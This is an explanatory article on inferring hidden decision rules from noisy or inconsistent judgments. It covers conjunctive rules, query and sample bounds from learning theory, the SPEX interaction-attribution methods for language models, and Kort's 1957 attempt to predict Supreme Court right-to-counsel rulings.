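# Recovering hidden decision rules from inconsistent model outputs

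## What it means to recover a decision rule

Decision-rule recovery is the attempt to infer the rule that produced a set of recorded judgments. A decision rule maps features of a case to a decision and is short enough to state. A feature is any property of the case that the rule may refer to, such as "income above a threshold". The judge can be a person, a committee or a computer program, and psychologists worked on the problem long before there were language models. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, fitted equations to the ratings of people who assessed others from test scores, to describe how they combined the scores. Language models now raise the same problem. Developers use them to grade the answers of other models, and researchers have tried them out on job and loan applications. Their judgments may follow a rule even though they often look inconsistent,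 with different answers for two applications that seem alike or for the same application on a second try.

A language model is a neural network, which turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Its weights are the learned numbers that set the strength of the network's connections, and they stay the same between queries until someone retrains the model. Its activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute for a particular input. Many auditors can see neither the weights nor the activations, so they rely on black-box testing, which means choosing inputs and observing outputs. They usually use the results to build a surrogate, a simpler model, such as a list of rules, that imitates the outputs of the model under audit. Fidelity is how well the surrogate's decisions agree with those of the original.

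### Conjunctive, disjunctive and additive rules

A lender might look at three yes-or-no features of an applicant: sufficient income, no missed payments, and a large enough deposit. A conjunctive rule accepts the applicant only if all three conditions hold, while a disjunctive rule accepts if at least one does. An additive rule assigns points to each feature and accepts if the total is above a cut-off, so sufficient income can make up for a missed payment. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) traces the conjunctive rule to work by psychologists in 1951 and 1964 and illustrates it with a tenant who considers only homes below a certain rent and within a certain distance of work. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) treats the absence of trade-offs as common to conjunctive and disjunctive rules.

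*Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2005) places conjunctive and disjunctive rules in one family, in which a case is accepted if it meets at least *t* of *m* criteria. With *t* = 1 the rule is disjunctive, and with *t* = *m* it is conjunctive. The paper mentions banks' screening of mortgage applications as an example. It also points out that any rule in the family can be written as a sum. For example, suppose three features are each scored 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a case is accepted only if the total is 3. This rule has an additive form, but a strength on one feature can't make up for a weakness on another. The type of rule therefore can't be determined just from the fact that its formula is a sum.

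### An exact rule that looks like a coin toss

Suppose that each of the three features is present in half of all applications, independently of the others, and that the lender accepts only if all three are present. The decisions involve no randomness. What an observer sees depends on how many of the features they have recorded.

| Features recorded | Acceptance rate when all recorded features are present |
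|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| One | 25% |
| Two | 50% |
| Three | 100% |

The observer who sees two features is the most easily misled. Among applicants who have both, the lender accepts half and rejects half, as if by coin toss. The other decisions do offer a clue, because the lender rejects every applicant who lacks one or both features. A lender who was erratic in all cases would accept some of them.

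An observer who records all three features can still miss the rule by fitting the wrong kind of model. The usual choice is a linear regression, which predicts the decision (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection) as a weighted sum. For this lender the best-fitting sum is −1/4 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/4, which gives a fully qualified applicant a score of only 0.5 and an applicant with two features 0.25. The variance of the decision is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64. Each feature contributes (1/4)² × 1/4 = 1/64, so the three together account for 3/64, which is 3/7 of the total, or about 43%. The other 57% comes entirely from the way the features act in combination, but an analyst could easily mistake it for noise.

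The 3/7 is low because a straight line is a poor match for a decision that jumps from 0 to 1. A sum with a cut-off can still reproduce all the lender's decisions, for example by accepting every score above 0.4 on the same fitted sum. Noise in the answers makes the rule harder to identify. In two simulated examples with five features and an "at least two" rule, Kohli and Jedidi obtained regressions with many significant coefficients from which nobody could have read the rule.

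Fidelity can mislead in the opposite direction. Since the lender rejects seven in eight applications, a surrogate that rejects everybody has a fidelity of 87.5%. A surrogate that uses two of the three conditions, and accepts whenever both hold, also scores 87.5%. A fidelity figure means little without a trivial surrogate's score on the same cases for comparison.

### Where inconsistency comes from

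Decisions can look inconsistent because they depend on a feature nobody recorded, as in the lender example, and this also happens with real language models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) had seven language models approve or reject 2,500 synthetic loan applications, in paired versions that differed in one attribute. In one pair, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, although the finances were identical. Across all the applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. An auditor who had recorded only income, debt and credit history could not have explained these reversals.

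The researchers collected only one answer per version, so any single reversal could be chance. Their evidence is the imbalance across many pairs, because chance should flip decisions about equally often in both directions. The sentences they added may also have changed more than the intended attribute. A language model wrote the variations, and a filter meant to catch such confounds (features that vary together with the one under test) removed 42% of the candidate attributes.

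Random sampling can also make a model's answers inconsistent. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely piece, and at zero the model almost always picks it. The noise rate is the probability that an answer differs from the one the underlying rule gives.

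Models also react to wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes to standard test questions without changing the correct answers. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a given model answered correctly. That half is an upper bound, because the researchers ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of wording from random sampling. What counts as wording and what counts as an unrecorded feature is partly the auditor's choice. Arcuschin and colleagues found that two of Google's Gemma models approved loans 3 to 4 percentage points more often when the application had a formal tone. An auditor who cares about finances would treat tone as wording, while one who wants to predict the decision would count it as a feature.

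A mixture of rules is harder to recognise. Suppose a model requires all three features on half of its runs and accepts any two on the other half. Repeated runs will then disagree on applications with exactly two features, which make up three eighths of the total, and agree on all the others. Noise concentrated in one region like this suggests that the model is switching between two rules. The switches can also be far apart, as when a provider replaces one version of a model with another. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brand recommendations of language models, warns that such drift is systematic but looks like noise in a snapshot. More repeats will not average it away. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging within one study reduces the variation from items, rewordings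 and repeats, but not the variation from the choice of model, temperature or scoring method.

Finally, there may be no stable rule. The model might give the same answer to each application every time, but no statement much shorter than the full list of answers would predict its answer to a new application. This is hard to establish, because an auditor who has recorded the wrong features will also fail to find a rule.

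### Repeating identical inputs

The easiest way to start telling these sources apart is to send the same input several times. If each answer departs from the rule independently with noise rate η, two answers to the same input disagree with probability 2η(1 − η), so disagreement in 9.5% of pairs suggests a noise rate of 5%. The auditor then takes different cases that match on every recorded feature, keeps the phrasing fixed, and computes the disagreement rate between them. If matched cases disagree more often than repeats do, the decisions depend on something outside the record.

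For the observer with two features, if the lender's answers carry 5% noise, repeats of one application disagree 9.5% of the time, while different applications that have both recorded features disagree 50% of the time. A lender who tossed a coin for these applicants would produce 50% on both measures. Repeats therefore distinguish the two lenders even though their recorded acceptance rates are the same. Matching on recorded features also requires no guess about the form of the rule, which is its main advantage over inspecting a regression for leftover variance. Methods that extract rules from outputs assume that the two disagreement rates will be close. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) explicitly assumes that inputs with identical recorded features yield similar outputs, and concedes that this can fail.

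The same logic separates randomness from the effects of wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models that compare answers A and B and each choose A half the time. One picks at random whatever the prompt, while the other always picks A under half of the phrasings and always picks B under the rest. Both have a total disagreement of 1/2, which is the sum of the disagreement between repeats of one prompt and the spread between prompts. All of the first model's disagreement is between repeats, and all of the second's is between prompts.

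Agreement between repeated calls should not reassure an auditor too much. In their measurements, lowering the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0 made the model more repeatable but also more dependent on phrasing. Disagreement between repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the component due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. At temperature zero, a mistake can become a persistent error that returns unchanged whenever the same input does, and repeating the call will never expose it on its own.

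Too few repeats can make an effect appear where none exists. Feng and colleagues ran a control in which all the supposedly different prompts were identical, so wording could have no effect. With two calls per condition, the standard estimate of the effect was still 0.041. The estimate fell to about zero when they counted agreement only between distinct calls. The theory of learning from noisy answers addresses how many queries a given noise rate requires.

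Hoffman had already used repetition with human judges, who rated the same profiles again after several days. One judge's ratings of intelligence correlated 0.948 with a weighted sum of the nine scores on each profile, and no variance remained unexplained once Hoffman allowed for the judge's unreliability. For a second judge, 17.7% of the variance remained unexplained after the same correction. This judge probably combined the scores in a way that a weighted sum does not capture. An unrecorded feature is unlikely to be the cause, because the profiles contained all the information the judge had.

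### Prediction, mechanism and new cases

An auditor who recovers a rule may claim that it predicts the model's outputs, that the model computes it internally, or that the model will continue to follow it on new cases. If the rule matches the model's outputs on cases not used to fit it, that supports the first claim but gives much weaker support to the other two.

Hoffman argued that even perfect prediction of a judge's ratings would not reveal the mental process behind them. In his example, a judge's ratings fit X + Y, but they fit the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY equally well, so no rating could show which formula the judge used. Judges' descriptions of their own methods are not a reliable guide either. One psychologist in Hoffman's paper described an elaborate method in which certain scores mattered only in pairs. An equation based on that description correlated 0.88 with his ratings, while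 a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Neural networks have the same ambiguity, since different internal mechanisms can produce the same pattern of outputs.

A network can carry information about a feature that has no effect on its outputs. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or of White applicants. Approvals did not depend on the name. Inside the network, however, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer, and adding a multiple of that difference at a sensitive layer reversed almost all the decisions being tested. The effect was strong in one direction and weak in the other. The multiples ranged from 5 to 40, far beyond the difference that a name produces by itself, so the experiment shows that the information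 can change decisions, but not that it does so in ordinary use. Retraining fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer was enough to make the model consistently biased, so the original outputs were also a poor guide to how the model would behave after a small change.

A rule can also fail on new cases when the model hasn't changed, because the old cases didn't include the combinations of inputs on which the rule is wrong. Kohli and Jedidi fitted two models to the diagnoses of 569 patients with breast tumours. One used a weighted sum and the other required at least two of seven warning signs, and they fitted almost equally well. For a tumour with low values on two particular measurements and high values on the rest, the weighted sum gave a 0.16% probability of malignancy, while the counting rule gave a probability above 50%. The data contained no such tumour, because cancer tends to alter many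 cell features together, so they couldn't be used to determine which model was right. An auditor of a language model can test the missing combination by submitting it as a query.

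## Finding a short rule behind noisy yes-or-no answers

The number of queries an audit needs depends on how noisy the answers are and whether the auditor can choose the inputs. Suppose a language model applies the lender's rule from the earlier example, which requires sufficient income, no missed payments and a large enough deposit, but each application now has 20 yes-or-no features. The other 17, such as having a guarantor or a permanent job, do not affect the decision. As before, each feature is independently present in half of all applications, so the rule accepts one in eight. The noise rate is 10%. The auditor knows the list of features but not which ones matter, and will tolerate a 5% chance of naming the wrong rule.

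### Elimination and the damage from one wrong label

Without noise, the auditor could find the rule from existing records by elimination. The auditor first lists all 40 possible conditions, two for each feature, since a rule might require a feature to be present or absent. The auditor then crosses out every condition that any accepted application fails. The three real conditions stay because every accepted application meets them. Each accepted application has a 1/2 chance of meeting any given irrelevant condition. After ten acceptances, the expected number of irrelevant conditions left is 34/1,024, or about 0.03, so the list almost certainly contains only the rule's three conditions. It takes about 80 records to get ten acceptances, and the auditor doesn't use the rejections.

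Suppose the model mistakenly accepts one applicant without a deposit. The auditor strikes out the deposit condition, and no later record can restore it. The remaining two-condition rule accepts a quarter of all applicants instead of an eighth. At a noise rate of 10%, 80 records contain about seven false acceptances, and a given real condition survives all seven with probability (3/7)⁷, which is less than 0.3%. The auditor usually ends up with an empty list, which is a rule that accepts everybody. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, point out the same weakness in any method that looks for a rule that agrees with every record, since a single error may mean that no such rule exists.

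### Flipping one feature at a time

An auditor who can submit applications needs only one that the rule really accepts. The auditor changes a single feature and resubmits it. If that feature is one of the three conditions, the correct answer becomes no. Otherwise, it stays yes. Twenty such changes reveal every condition. A rejected application is a much less useful starting point, because an applicant who lacks both income and a deposit is still rejected when the auditor adds only one of them.

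To deal with noise, the auditor submits each altered application *r* times and takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least half of the answers are wrong, although the expected share of wrong answers is η. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent answers strays from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−2*r*(1/2 − η)²). With *n* features to test, the chance of any wrong vote stays below δ if each vote fails with probability at most δ/*n*. Solving for *r* gives

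*r* ≥ ln(*n*/δ) / (2(1/2 − η)²).

Here *n* = 20, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1. The numerator is ln 400 = 5.99 and the denominator is 0.32, so *r* must be at least 18.7. Nineteen repetitions for each of 20 features make 380 queries.

The formula overestimates how many repetitions are needed. An exact binomial calculation shows that nine per feature, or 180 queries, keep the total risk below 2%. The number needed rises steeply as the noise rate approaches one half. At η = 0.4 the formula gives 300 repetitions per feature. At exactly one half, each label is a fair coin toss and no amount of computation helps, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains. The auditor doesn't need to know η beforehand and can estimate it from how often repeated queries disagree.

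The 380 queries don't include the search for a starting application. A single yes is weak evidence that an application qualifies. Of all applications, 11.25% get a correct yes and 8.75% get a mistaken one, so a yes is right only 56% of the time. If the auditor submits random applications and, after each yes, resubmits that application 19 times, the search takes about 43 queries on average.

The votes show only what happens when one feature of one application changes, so the hidden rule could still depend on combinations that the auditor never tried. The auditor can check this by creating new applications that meet the three conditions and have random values for the other 17 features. If these conditions are the complete rule, about 90% of the new applications should get a yes.

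### Learning from records alone

An auditor often has only past decisions to work from. Angluin and Laird look for the rule that disagrees with the fewest records, rather than one that matches them all. If noise flips each recorded answer independently with probability η, the true rule disagrees with a record with probability η. A candidate that differs from the true rule on a fraction *d* of applications disagrees with probability η + *d*(1 − 2η). If the auditor wants an error of at most ε = 5% and η is 10%, any unacceptable candidate therefore has a disagreement rate at least ε(1 − 2η), or 4 percentage points, above that of the true rule.

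The sample has to be large enough for this gap to show. It is enough if the true rule's observed rate stays below the midpoint of the gap and every unacceptable candidate's rate stays above it. With *N* candidate rules, Hoeffding's inequality gives

*m* ≥ 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

records. A conjunctive rule can require each feature, forbid it or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, candidates. The numerator is then 51.3, the denominator is 0.0016, and the result is about 32,000 records. Without noise, the corresponding formula, (1/ε) ln(*N*/δ), gives about 500.

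The figure of 32,000 is an upper bound on the number of records needed, so it doesn't show that records are 84 times less efficient than queries. Angluin and Laird mention a better bound by Laird that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalises Laird's result to a wider range of rule classes.

The constructed audit allows a sharper estimate. A wrong candidate can fit the labels at least as well as the true rule only if at least half the labels are wrong among the records where the two differ. For a candidate that is wrong on 5% of applications, the probability of this is at most 0.98^*m* by a Chernoff bound, which is tighter than Hoeffding's here. Summing this bound over 3.5 billion candidates shows that about 1,240 records are enough. If the auditor assumes that the rule has at most three conditions, only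 9,921 candidates remain and about 600 records are enough. Every wrong conjunctive rule in this example differs from the true one on at least 6.25% of applications, so an error below 5% means that the auditor has found the exact rule, just as with the flips. Choosing the inputs takes about a third as many queries as the 1,240 records if one counts 380 queries, or about a seventh if one counts 180.

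The auditor can test conditions one by one instead of checking billions of candidates, which is slow. Among the applications without a deposit, every yes is an error, so the acceptance rate is 10%. Among those without a guarantor it is 20%, the same as among all applications. The auditor can also correct for the error rate η, because the observed rate equals η + (1 − 2η) times the true rate. This turns 10% and 20% into 0 and 12.5%. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,700 records are enough to tell all 40 conditions apart. Angluin and Laird prove that a version of this method also works when each condition is itself a short disjunction, such as "a guarantor or a large deposit", and that its running time stays manageable as the number of features grows.

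Kearns turned the idea into a general theory in *Efficient noise-tolerant learning from statistical queries*. His learner never sees individual records and can only request estimates of probabilities, such as the share of applications that lack a deposit and get a yes. An algorithm that works under this restriction can also tolerate random label errors, because it never relies on any single label. Elimination violates the restriction whenever it removes a condition because of one record.

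The restriction makes some rules hard to find. Under a parity rule, for example, a model says yes if an odd number of certain features are present. If there are two or more such features, the acceptance rate is one half whether or not any one of them is present, so the tallies don't help identify them. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found a class of parity rules that an efficient algorithm can learn from noisy examples but no statistical-query algorithm can. An auditor who can flip features avoids this problem because flipping a relevant feature reverses the answer.

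### Persistent errors, confounds and rare rules

The vote over 19 repetitions can't correct persistent errors, because it works only when each answer is wrong independently of the others. If 10% of distinct inputs have a persistent error, the probability that all 20 flips give the right answer is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. On average, 1.7 of the 17 irrelevant features will look like conditions of the rule.

The auditor can fix this by voting over different applications. The auditor holds the conditions suspected after the first round fixed, gives the remaining features random values, and then flips each suspected condition in 19 such applications instead of 19 copies of one. If flipping a condition leaves the acceptance rate near 90%, the auditor rules it out. If the first round missed a real condition, which happens in 27% of cases, the acceptance rate is only about 50% before any flip, so the auditor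 can tell that a condition is missing. The tallies over past records need no change, because 20 features allow more than a million different applications and few of them will occur twice.

Even this assumes that errors are equally likely on all applications, but a model may well make more mistakes on some kinds than on others. Angluin and Laird illustrate the problem with two kinds of case, *a* and *b*, which make up 10% and 90% of the total. The true rule accepts both, but labels for *a* are wrong 60% of the time and labels for *b* 48% of the time. The true rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, while a rule that accepts only *b* disagrees with 47.2%. An auditor who chose the best-fitting rule would choose the wrong one, and more records would only make the auditor more confident in it.

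Past records can also fail to identify the rule when two features are confounded. Suppose sufficient income and a permanent job go together in 98% of past applications. A rule that uses the job instead of the income gives a different decision in at most 2% of cases, so it passes the 5% tolerance. If the two features always go together, no number of records can separate them, and the auditor has to submit an application with sufficient income and no permanent job. This may be hard in real text, because a mention of a senior post elsewhere in the application still hints at a permanent job.

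Flips can also fail when the rule has more than one route to acceptance. Suppose the model accepts applicants with sufficient income, no missed payments and a deposit, and also those with sufficient income, a guarantor and a permanent job. If an applicant qualifies by both routes, removing the deposit or the guarantor changes nothing, because the other route still applies. Only flipping income changes the decision, so the auditor wrongly concludes that income is the whole rule. Of random applications, 1/32 satisfy both routes and 7/32 are accepted, so one accepted application in seven leads to this mistake.

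The problem disappears for this applicant if the auditor keeps each harmless change in place while trying the next. Once the deposit is gone, removing either the guarantor or the job flips the decision, which reveals one complete clause but not the other. A surrogate with only the first clause still agrees with the rule on 90.6% of random applications, so the auditor has to look specifically for accepted applicants who don't satisfy that clause.

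The most serious obstacle is a rule that rarely accepts an application. A rule with ten required features accepts one random application in 1,024. There is a 61% chance that 500 random queries will include none that it accepts, and a 95% chance of including at least one takes about 3,070 queries. Noise makes the search harder, because more than 99% of the yes answers are errors. If the auditor runs 19 repeats of every application that gets a yes, finding one true acceptance takes about 3,300 queries on average. The flips then take 380 queries, the same as for the three-condition rule.

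The bounds for passive records don't help here because they only guarantee a rule that is wrong on at most 5% of applications, and a rule that rejects everybody is wrong on less than 0.1%. One genuine acceptance from another source, such as a complaint or an old decision, is more useful to an auditor than thousands of random queries.

### When no conjunction fits exactly

So far we have assumed that an exact conjunctive rule lies beneath the noise. A real judge may follow a conjunction in most cases and depart from it in the rest, for reasons that aren't random. Finding the conjunction that fits best can then be extremely hard for the auditor.

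Angluin and Laird show that finding the conjunction (a rule that requires every feature it lists) with the fewest errors is NP-complete in general. This means that nobody knows a method that solves all large instances in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof translates a known hard problem into this one, that of finding the smallest set of points in a network such that every link has at least one end in the set. Each point becomes a feature. For each point there is one accepted application that lacks only that feature, and for each link there are many copies of a rejected application that lacks only the features at its two ends. To get the rejections right, a rule must require the feature for at least one end of every link. Each feature it requires adds one error among the acceptances, so the conjunction with the fewest errors gives the smallest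 set of points.

Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved a much stronger result in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*. Even when some conjunction agrees with 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a rule that agrees with 51%, barely better than tossing a coin. The same holds for any other pair of percentages this close to 100% and 50%. The problem remains NP-hard if the search allows additive rules with a cut-off, which can express every conjunction. In the paper's construction, the accepted and rejected examples match in their first few moments, which include the frequency of each feature and of each small group of features. The exceptions therefore hide the differences that the previous method's tallies rely on.

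These results describe the worst case, and they don't make the 20-feature audit hopeless. A computer can quickly check all 9,921 rules with up to three conditions, whatever the exceptions look like. The search becomes difficult with hundreds of features and long rules. The source of the data also matters. Kizilkaya reports in *CSCI699*, a set of lecture notes, that additive rules with a cut-off can be fitted efficiently despite arbitrary exceptions if the inputs are uniformly random. An auditor who can choose the inputs can pick them uniformly at random.

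### Short rules for shoppers' choices

Marketing researchers face the passive version of this problem, and they have very few decisions from each person. Shoppers often narrow a large range of products to a few, called the consideration set, before comparing those in detail. Hauser argues in *Consideration-set heuristics* that using simple rules for this first step is rational when there are many products or features to examine.

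In *Disjunctions of Conjunctions, Cognitive Simplicity, and Consideration Sets* (2010), John Hauser and colleagues fitted disjunctions of conjunctions to individual shoppers. Such a rule accepts a product that satisfies at least one of several conjunctive rules. A shopper might consider a satellite navigation device if it is cheap and small, or if it has a large screen and a long battery life. Conjunctive rules, disjunctive rules, and Kohli and Jedidi's "at least *t* of *m*" rules are all special cases of this form. For example, a product has "at least two of three" features if it has at least one of the three possible pairs.

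The form is so flexible that it needs a limit. Without one, a rule could have a separate clause for every accepted product, with all of that product's features as conditions. Such a rule would reproduce the observed choices perfectly but reject every new product. Hauser and colleagues therefore developed two methods that search only for what they called cognitively simple rules, which have few clauses and few features in each. They fitted the rules to one set of shoppers' choices about which navigation devices to consider and tested them on another.

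On the second set, the two methods predicted better than ten benchmark methods, measured both by the share of correct predictions and by a measure from information theory. The advantage held when the researchers changed how they asked about consideration, how they presented the products, and which group they asked. Because some of the benchmarks were additive models, the result suggests that a short list of alternatives describes these choices better than a weighted sum does. The researchers could test only the predictions, not the recovered clauses, because nobody knew the shoppers' actual rules.

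### Combinations of words in a prompt

An auditor of a language model often has no list of 20 features and may have only a prompt with hundreds of words, any combination of which could have caused the answer. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) treats each word or sentence of one prompt as a feature that is either present or masked (replaced by a placeholder). It queries the model with many masked versions of the prompt and looks for the combinations that drive the output. The output is a number, such as the score the model gives "positive" for a film review, so it can show a shift too small to change the decision.

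Their method starts from the fact that any function of yes-or-no features is a sum of parity terms, one for each possible set of features. The weight of a term, its Fourier coefficient, is half the difference between the average output when an even number of the set's features are present and the average when an odd number are. Let *s* be −1 for a feature that is present and +1 for one that is masked. The lender's three-condition rule is then

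(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)/8.

This product expands into eight terms, each with a coefficient of 1/8 or −1/8. All the other coefficients are zero, and with 20 features there are more than a million of them. A short conjunction is therefore sparse in the sense the method requires.

SPEX finds the large coefficients without listing all the candidates. It begins with 256 masks, chosen so that the coefficients fall into 256 groups and the outputs give only the sum of each group. If few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one large coefficient. SPEX then changes all the masks by a fixed pattern, which reverses the sign of a coefficient if its set shares an odd number of features with the pattern. After about 40 such changes, the sequence of signs identifies the set.

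Small coefficients in the same group can corrupt some of the signs. The patterns therefore come from an error-correcting code, so the algorithm can still identify a coefficient when some signs are wrong. It then subtracts that coefficient, which may expose another in the same group. The algorithm uses three independent groupings.

This takes 31,488 model calls for an input of 93 to 215 features, and each doubling of the number of features adds only 3,840 calls. An exhaustive search would take far more, since 100 features contain about 75 million sets of five. Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of the variance in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces on new random masks. The table compares SPEX with LIME, a common method that fits a weighted sum of single features.

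| Task | Length of input | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions on a paragraph | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Questions on several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

On short inputs, methods that enumerate all small combinations do about as well as SPEX, and occasionally slightly better, but SPEX still runs on inputs too long for enumeration. The faithfulness figures come from texts with about half of the words removed at random. High faithfulness therefore means that the surrogate predicts the model's response to these incomplete texts, which may differ from its response to complete ones.

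Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. A method that scores words one by one attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX, which also scores combinations of words, found that both occurrences together with "pulling" and "lever" contributed to the error. This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle instead of the altered one, though the evidence comes from a single prompt.

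The researchers began to test such findings, in a small way, with Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct, which was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, about not having stretched, although that sentence is another reason to leave the lever alone. When the researchers deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

Tens of thousands of calls for one prompt are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number by a factor of about ten by using a second regularity. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues found that when a combination of features matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too. For the strongest combinations, more than 80% of the subsets with one feature fewer were also among the strongest. A conjunctive rule has this property in full, since all its subsets have coefficients of the same size.

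ProxySPEX queries the model with random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, and they are good at building large combinations out of smaller ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without further model calls, and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the faithfulness of the full set. For 100 features, the number of masks in Butler and colleagues' experiments ranges from about 1,300 to 5,300. They put SPEX's requirement at about 20,000 calls for an input of this size, lower than the 31,488 that Kang and colleagues report for their standard setting. Running time fell by less than the number of calls did, about threefold on film reviews and fivefold on images with captions.

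The regularity is less well supported than the method's results. The evidence comes from 20 samples from each of two tasks, one using a small text classifier and the other a model that matches images to captions, and it covers only combinations that SPEX had already found. Butler and colleagues also simulated functions built from random sets of five features whose subsets had no effect of their own, as in parity rules, and the trees did badly on them.

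Long conjunctions are a problem for both methods. A ten-condition rule has 1,024 coefficients, each of size 1/1,024, and random masks leave all ten conditions intact in only one of every 1,024 queries on average. The masks may still detect a weak signal if the model's score rises as more conditions are met. But if the score jumps only when all ten are met, tens of thousands of queries will include a few dozen informative ones at best. SPEX's standard setting is also designed for combinations of only about five features.

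Both methods also explain one prompt at a time. If the model rejects an applicant for lack of a deposit, masking other parts of the application may not change the output, and the explanation would then miss the income condition. To derive a decision rule, the auditor has to collect explanations from many prompts and translate combinations of words into features such as "sufficient income". *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) calls this weakness of SPEX a "persistent semantic gap". In the questions about several articles, SPEX recovered more of the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant than rival methods did. However, the annotations were a flat list, so they can confirm that SPEX found the right pieces of text, but not that the model combined them in the way SPEX reported.

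## Supreme Court rulings and the COMPAS risk score

Researchers looking for the rule behind US Supreme Court rulings have only past decisions to study, because they can't submit invented appeals that differ in a single fact. Researchers who studied COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, had the same limitation. In both cases the decisions looked erratic to many observers, and the attempt to find a rule ended in a published dispute.

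### The right to counsel after Betts v. Brady

In Betts v. Brady (1942), the Court held by six votes to three that states did not have to appoint a lawyer for a defendant unless there were "special circumstances". Teaching American History's *Gideon v. Wainwright* explains that the model for such circumstances was Powell v. Alabama, a case from ten years earlier in which young Black defendants had faced the death penalty with almost no legal help. After Betts, the justices had to decide in each new appeal whether the facts were special enough.

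They did so in at least 22 cases over the next 21 years, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Looking Back on Gideon v. Wainwright*. Near the end of this period, Justice Harlan conceded that the Betts rule had failed as a constitutional guide. Hans Baade recalled in his *Foreword* (1963) to a collection of papers on the scientific study of law that most legal commentators thought the decisions had become almost arbitrary.

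The political scientist Fred Kort thought the Court was more consistent than this. In *Predicting Supreme Court Decisions Mathematically* (1957), he set aside the legal reasoning in the opinions and recorded only the facts the justices emphasised and their votes to uphold or overturn the conviction. The facts included the defendant's youth, the absence of a lawyer at various stages, pressure to plead guilty and a charge that carried the death penalty. Kort planned to use some of the cases to give each fact a numerical weight, and then to predict the rest from the weights of their facts.

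He calculated the weights with a formula of his own. He first gave each fact a preliminary value, usually below 1, derived from the justices' votes in a case where the fact appeared. He multiplied the square root of this value by 10. Because the other facts in the case could also have influenced the votes, he then squared the total of their preliminary values, divided it by 10, and subtracted the result. Finally, he added a constant. For example, if the constant were 5, a fact with a preliminary value of 0.36 in a case whose other facts totalled 4 would get a weight of 6 − 1.6 + 5 = 9.4.

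Kort's footnotes justify most of these steps as ways of avoiding negative numbers. The constant had to be at least 5 because of a single case, De Meerleer v. Michigan. Nothing about how judges think implies a square root or a division by 10, so only successful predictions could support the formula.

### Fourteen cases and twenty-six weights

A year later, the economist Franklin Fisher criticized the method in *The Mathematical Analysis of Supreme Court Decisions* (1958). He pointed out that Kort had derived his weights from fourteen cases, which can determine at most fourteen weights. There were 26 facts, so Kort was guessing at least twelve of the weights.

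Because there are so few cases, a good fit is also weak evidence of how the Court decided. Fourteen equations with 26 unknowns normally have infinitely many solutions whatever the outcomes, so somebody could have found weights that reproduced every result even if the Court had tossed a coin in each case. Even with 30 cases, 26 weights and a cut-off can reproduce all but about one in a million of the possible patterns of outcomes, provided that the facts are not redundant and that weights may be negative. This follows from a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Fisher allowed only weights of zero or more, which removes some of this freedom. Such weights cannot fit the record if a losing defendant had every favourable fact that a winning one had.

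A pair of cases like that would be direct evidence of inconsistency, and Fisher noted that anyone could find it by inspection. But the absence of such pairs is only weak evidence that the Court was consistent. Suppose a court decides 30 cases by tossing a coin, with 15 wins and 15 losses, and each of the 26 facts is independently present in half of the cases. The probability that a given losing case contains all the facts of a given winning case is then (3/4)²⁶, or about 0.06%. Across the 225 possible pairs, the expected number of contradictions is 0.13. If each fact is present in a quarter of the cases, which is probably closer to real appeals, the expected number is still only about one.

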